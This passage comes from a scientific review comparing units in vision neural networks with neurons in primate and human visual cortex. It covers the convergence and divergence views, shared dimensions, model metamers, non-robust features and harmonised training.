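### Claims that survive the change to directions

It is much easier to find a match among directions than among single units, because with enough neurons, some weighted sum will resemble almost any simple signal in the image. Finding a matching direction is therefore weaker evidence of a counterpart than finding a matching neuron, and failing to find a matching direction is stronger evidence against a counterpart than failing to find a matching neuron.

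Claims that a unit has no biological counterpart are weakest when the unit is polysemantic. If the brain has neurons for each of the two curves that Gorton's double-curve unit responds to, we would learn little from finding that no single neuron responds to both. The same is true of the polysemantic units in CLIP. Researchers would have to separate each unit's components and look for a counterpart to each one.

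The watermark unit in ResNet18 is a weaker example of a unit with no biological counterpart than it seems. Monkeys cannot read Chinese, but the characters add many fine strokes to a photograph, and some neurons in a monkey's visual system must respond to those strokes. A weighted sum of such neurons could probably separate watermarked photographs from clean ones. The example would then support only the narrower claim that monkeys probably have no neuron devoted to written characters.

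Weighted sums of neurons' responses failed to match the units that Muzellec and Kar call unique. A different division of the same signals among neurons can't explain this failure, at least before rectification, because a weighted sum could recombine them. Recording too few neurons could still explain it, and so could superposition in the brain.

The choice of what to compare matters less for high-low frequency detectors. They appear as single units in several convolutional networks, and DINOv2 has features that seem to respond to the same kind of change. Their partial counterparts in mice are also single neurons, so the comparison does not depend on finding a suitable weighted sum.

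Comparing directions instead of single units doesn't affect the claim that the mechanisms of padding detectors and register neurons have no biological counterpart. Those mechanisms depend on padding and tokens, which brains lack.

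## Why learned and evolved features differ

Apart from border units and register neurons, most of the candidates consist of ordinary filters and weights, and a brain could in principle build something similar. If brains do lack these response types, the reason must be what the networks learned or how they learned it.

### The convergence view

Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that networks with different designs and training end up with similar features. On this view, a feature such as a change in texture recurs because it helps any system make sense of the visual world, so evolution should have found most of the useful ones too. A unit without a known counterpart would then probably match a neuron that physiologists have not found yet. The bipartite neurons in mouse V1 fit this expectation.

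In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to the summary in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some process images and others process text. Chen and Bonner (2025) mention a possible reason in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. Objects, materials and lighting produce every natural image, so the best strategy for many difficult tasks may be to represent those causes, which are the same for every system.

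Other researchers dispute the hypothesis. Some argue that common similarity measures give inflated values for wide and deep networks, and that the networks are alike mainly in which images are close neighbours. Others point out that networks can behave alike while representing images very differently.

The convergence view is hard to refute with recordings, because after a failed search anyone can say that the matching neuron exists but was not near an electrode. But if the view is right, features that many networks share should match the brain better than features found in only one, and researchers can check this.

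### The divergence view

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that engineering progress now leads networks away from biology. On Brain-Score, networks predicted macaque IT better as they became more accurate on ImageNet, up to an accuracy of about 70%, where they explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher accuracy did worse. The team found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

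They argue that this happens because a network trained to label ever more photographs correctly will use any cue that helps, including background textures and watermarks. To compare these cues with the ones people use, the team had volunteers play a game called ClickMe, in which they marked the parts of a photograph that identify the object. The team then mapped which pixels most affected each network's decision. The volunteers' marks agreed best with the maps for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and agreed less with those for more accurate networks. If this explanation is right, one would expect to find units like those Muzellec and Kar call unique.

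The reversal is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways at once, so the analysis shows a decline without identifying its cause. Among the more accurate networks, neither architecture, number of weights nor variety of training data explained which ones matched IT better.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues question even the earlier agreement between networks and brains. They argue that a network can predict the brain's responses to photographs using features that merely occur alongside the ones the brain uses. For example, fur and body shape usually occur together in photographs of animals, so a network that relies on fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. To tell whether a network relies on fur or shape, researchers need images in which the two don't occur together.

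### Dimensions that many networks share

Chen and Bonner tested whether shared features match the brain better, using more than 200,000 dimensions from dozens of networks. Each dimension is a principal component of a layer. The first component is the direction along which the layer's responses to different images vary most, the second is the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For each dimension *d*, they calculated

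universality(d) = median of r(d, m) over the other networks *m*

brain similarity(d) = mean of r(d, n) over the people *n*

Here *r(d, m)* is the correlation, measured on held-out images, between the dimension and its best prediction from the units of network *m*. For *r(d, n)*, the prediction comes from the fMRI responses of person *n*. Brain similarity is therefore a form of reverse predictivity applied to directions instead of units.

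| How the networks differed | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The dimensions that nearly all networks shared were also the ones that brain activity predicted best. Hardly any dimensions matched the brain well but appeared in only a few networks, which suggests that brain-like features don't require a special architecture or task. Dimensions with more variance tend to be both more universal and easier to predict, and controlling for variance weakens the relationship but doesn't eliminate it.

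These results support the convergence view, but most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. Each network apparently contains a small set of shared, brain-like dimensions and a much larger set specific to that network. Many of the network-specific dimensions have little variance, so counting them may exaggerate their importance.

Chen and Bonner also warn that universality depends on which networks one compares. If every network had learned to count red pixels, that dimension would be universal but useless to a brain. Untrained networks also share dimensions, because photographs affect any stack of random filters in similar ways, but those dimensions match the brain much less well.

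When the researchers reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its agreement with the brain did not fall. They measured agreement by comparing tables of differences between images, as Dipani and Ratan Murty did, which gives high-variance dimensions a lot of weight. A dimension's contribution to the variation in a table of squared distances grows with the square of its variance. If 1,000 independent dimensions have variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first ten hold 39% of the total variance but account for about 94% of the variation in the table.

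Networks and brains could therefore match or differ on hundreds of smaller dimensions with little effect on the result. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share dimensions far down the ranking, over a range of nearly four orders of magnitude, so these smaller dimensions are not just noise in the brain.

The dimensions specific to one network are also hard to describe. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, volunteers viewed the 64 highest-scoring images for a dimension and judged whether they had a concept in common, a similar appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. A search for counterparts that starts from features researchers can name will therefore miss most of the dimensions specific to a network.

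### Model metamers

Comparing how units and neurons respond to photographs reveals little about which changes to an image the two systems ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. A model metamer is a synthetic image that differs from a natural image but that a network treats as the same.

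To make one, the team recorded the responses *a(x)* of all the units at one stage of a network to a photograph *x*. They then started from an image of random noise, *x′*, and changed its pixels step by step to minimise

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

A metamer reproduces the responses of a whole stage of the network, unlike a feature visualization. The team accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original photograph and responded to the two images far more similarly than to a random pair of photographs.

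People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early stages generally looked like the original photographs. Recognition declined through the later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Recognition declined this way in all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger collections of images.

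Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labels cannot be the whole cause. Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, and these networks also gave similar results.

A unit that matches a neuron well on photographs may therefore not match it on other images. If a metamer reproduces a late stage's responses to a photograph of a dog, any dog-head unit in that stage responds about as strongly to the noise-like metamer as to the photograph. An IT neuron might not, but the team tested people's judgements and did not record from neurons. Recording from IT neurons in monkeys while they view the metamers would help to answer this.

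The team also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be those that people recognised. This counts against a simple version of the divergence view, in which training on photographs leads every network to the same unbiological strategy, because such networks should recognise one another's metamers. Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network, as are most of Chen and Bonner's dimensions.

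People might also have peculiar invariances. Nobody can test this by making metamers for a particular person, because the method requires access to every response at a stage of processing. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are unlikely to explain the result, since some changes to training or architecture made networks much less peculiar. Those changes show that the peculiarity is avoidable, but they don't show whether brains have it.

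One such change was adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images with tiny alterations chosen to make it fail. Both people and other networks were better at recognising metamers made from networks trained this way, although people still found metamers from late stages harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect.

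The metamer test also reveals differences that the usual brain-prediction scores do not. Among 26 vision networks, how well a network predicted responses in V4 or IT had no statistically significant relationship with how recognisable its metamers were.

### Non-robust features

Some unbiological patterns seem to be common to many networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied the tiny image changes that make networks fail. They took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one, almost invisibly, until a trained network gave it a randomly chosen label, which they then treated as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat".

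A new network trained only on these relabelled pictures correctly labelled about 63% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. People could see nothing that connected the training pictures to their labels, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns in the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features. They help predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but a tiny alteration can reverse them.

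A stricter version gave all images of a class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. Anything the network learned from the dogs' visible shape would therefore lead it to the wrong answer on ordinary photographs. It still classified about 44% of those photographs correctly.

Later work qualified the claim. Gabriel Goh found that robust features explained part of the result in the random version, but not in the stricter one. Preetum Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network but from which a new network learned nothing useful, which suggests that some adversarial alterations only exploit faults in a particular network. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels, and questioned whether such features are real features of the images.

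A unit that responded to a non-robust feature would be a good candidate for a unit with no biological counterpart, yet it might appear in many networks. Finding the same unit in many networks is therefore weaker evidence that it has a counterpart than the convergence view implies, especially when all the networks learned from similar labels. Ilyas and colleagues did not record from neurons, so their experiment does not show whether brains represent these patterns at all.

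### Harmonised training

Researchers can test the divergence view by changing which parts of a photograph a network relies on. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, used a training method called the neural harmonizer. It minimises

L = L_labels + λ_1 Σ ‖M_i − H_i‖ + λ_2 Σ θ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second, *M_i* is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's decision, and *H_i* is the map that ClickMe players made for the same photograph. The sum compares the maps at several levels of blur, after putting them on the same scale and setting negative values to zero. The last term penalises large weights *θ*.

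The team trained six networks this way, using human maps for 200,000 images. They then compared how well these and 135 other networks predicted recordings of 95 IT neurons in two macaques. The harmonised networks predicted all three groups of neurons significantly better than the best of the others. In highly accurate standard networks, the best-fitting units often responded to the background, while the neurons responded to faces and other objects.

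The six networks included both convolutional designs and designs with attention, so neither design seems to prevent a better match. The researchers conclude that training and data are a bigger problem than architecture. This is plausible, but each monkey saw only 14 images, and all the neurons came from areas selective for faces. The other networks were also trained differently, so the human maps may not account for the whole gain.

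The method also gives networks information that no animal receives. It shows that a network can learn features closer to those of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but it doesn't show how the brain acquires them. Some of the 135 networks in the comparison had adversarial training. This training had made metamers more recognisable, but it did not improve the match with IT. A training method that corrects one difference between networks and brains can therefore leave another.

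### Varying the images, the task or the architecture

Most networks in these comparisons were built for other purposes and differ in several ways. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), networks with different architectures, training data and objectives matched human visual cortex about equally well. Researchers cannot tell from such scores which factor matters, so some now train their own networks and change one factor at a time.

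Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They trained one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells, using 10 million images for each. During training, all three became better at predicting human brain activity, but the copy trained on everyday photographs did best, even in V1. The researchers suggest that this is because people grow up seeing such scenes. However, the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday scenes, so the other two copies may have done worse because the test images were unlike the ones they were trained on.

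Raugel and colleagues also varied the size of the network. The average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. This does not necessarily conflict with the decline that Linsley, Feng and Serre describe, because the two results concern different measurements. Raugel and colleagues averaged over large parts of the human brain and found that size helped most in high-level regions such as prefrontal cortex, while the decline concerned neurons in macaque IT.

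Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied only the labels in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They took principal components of a trained network's responses to ImageNet photographs and split the photographs at the median of each component. Three splits give eight broad classes. Networks trained from scratch on as few as eight classes matched macaque IT and the high-level human visual areas at least as well as a network trained on the usual 1,000 labels.

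The choice of classes mattered. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels, which mostly separate images by properties such as brightness, did worse than an untrained network. The successful classes came from networks already trained on images, so the new networks had indirect access to what those networks had learned. However, the researchers saw similar trends with broad categories from a dictionary of concepts and with distinctions they chose by hand.

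Detailed labels such as dog breeds therefore seem unnecessary for a good overall match with the brain. Researchers could check whether these networks have units as specialised for dog heads as those in InceptionV1.

*Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals* (Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues) provides the clearest link between a network's training task and its units without biological counterparts. Networks trained to predict how memorable an image is explained some variance in inferior temporal cortex (IT) that object-recognition networks did not, and had fewer units unlike the brain than those networks did. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from training networks for one task when IT serves several.

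Similarly, a network trained to name objects may not need the features that the brain uses outside its object-recognition pathway. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compares AlexNet with three streams of human visual cortex. With ordinary regression, the trained network predicts all three about equally well. A stricter measure, which accounts for how a system divides information among its axes, gives 0.187 for the ventral (object-recognition) stream but only 0.058 and 0.047 for the dorsal and lateral streams.

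The evidence for an effect of architecture is weaker. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares 64 networks of four architectural types, all trained on the same ImageNet labels, and finds no significant difference between the types in how universal their dimensions are. Some groups were small, and one had only three networks, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. All four types are also engineered, and they may have more in common with one another than with a brain.

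### Evolution, development, energy and movement

Researchers cannot rerun evolution under different conditions, but an untrained network gives a rough idea of what built-in structure can do. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison, an untrained convolutional network matched macaque V1 better than any of the trained networks. Much of the similarity came from its architecture alone, which applies the same filters across the whole image and pools neighbouring responses.

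Evolution could similarly have given V1 a useful structure before any experience. An untrained network's filters are random and unlikely to form a tidy set of edge detectors, so a layer can match V1 overall on this measure without having the response types for which V1 is known.

Raugel and colleagues found that their largest network reached half its final match with the brain after about 800 million images. A person making three glances a second for sixteen hours a day would need almost thirteen years to see that many. Children see well long before then, so the brain must either start with more built-in structure or learn more from each glance, but these experiments don't show which.

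The match with different brain regions also rose at different times during training. The regions that matched later tended to be those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). However, distance from V1 predicted the order better (0.91), and all the recordings came from adults. The order may therefore reflect how complex each region's features are rather than how a child's brain develops.

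Brains have limited energy, a constraint that the training experiments described here leave out. A neuron uses energy whenever it fires, but the training does not penalize activity in the networks. Researchers could add such a penalty and see which units disappear. Linsley, Feng and Serre doubt that networks would develop two other properties of the brain unless researchers built them in: neural noise and the arrangement of neurons with similar preferences near one another. It is still unclear how much either property affects what neurons respond to.

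Animals also move their eyes and bodies, so they see the same object from many angles in quick succession and can influence what they see next. Training on video captures only part of this, because the network doesn't control the camera. Linsley, Feng and Serre propose training networks in realistic simulated worlds, and acknowledge that earlier, smaller attempts at lifelike training had mixed results. To test whether the lack of movement explains why some units have no known biological counterpart, researchers would need to train one network in a simulated world and another on the same views in shuffled order, then compare their units.
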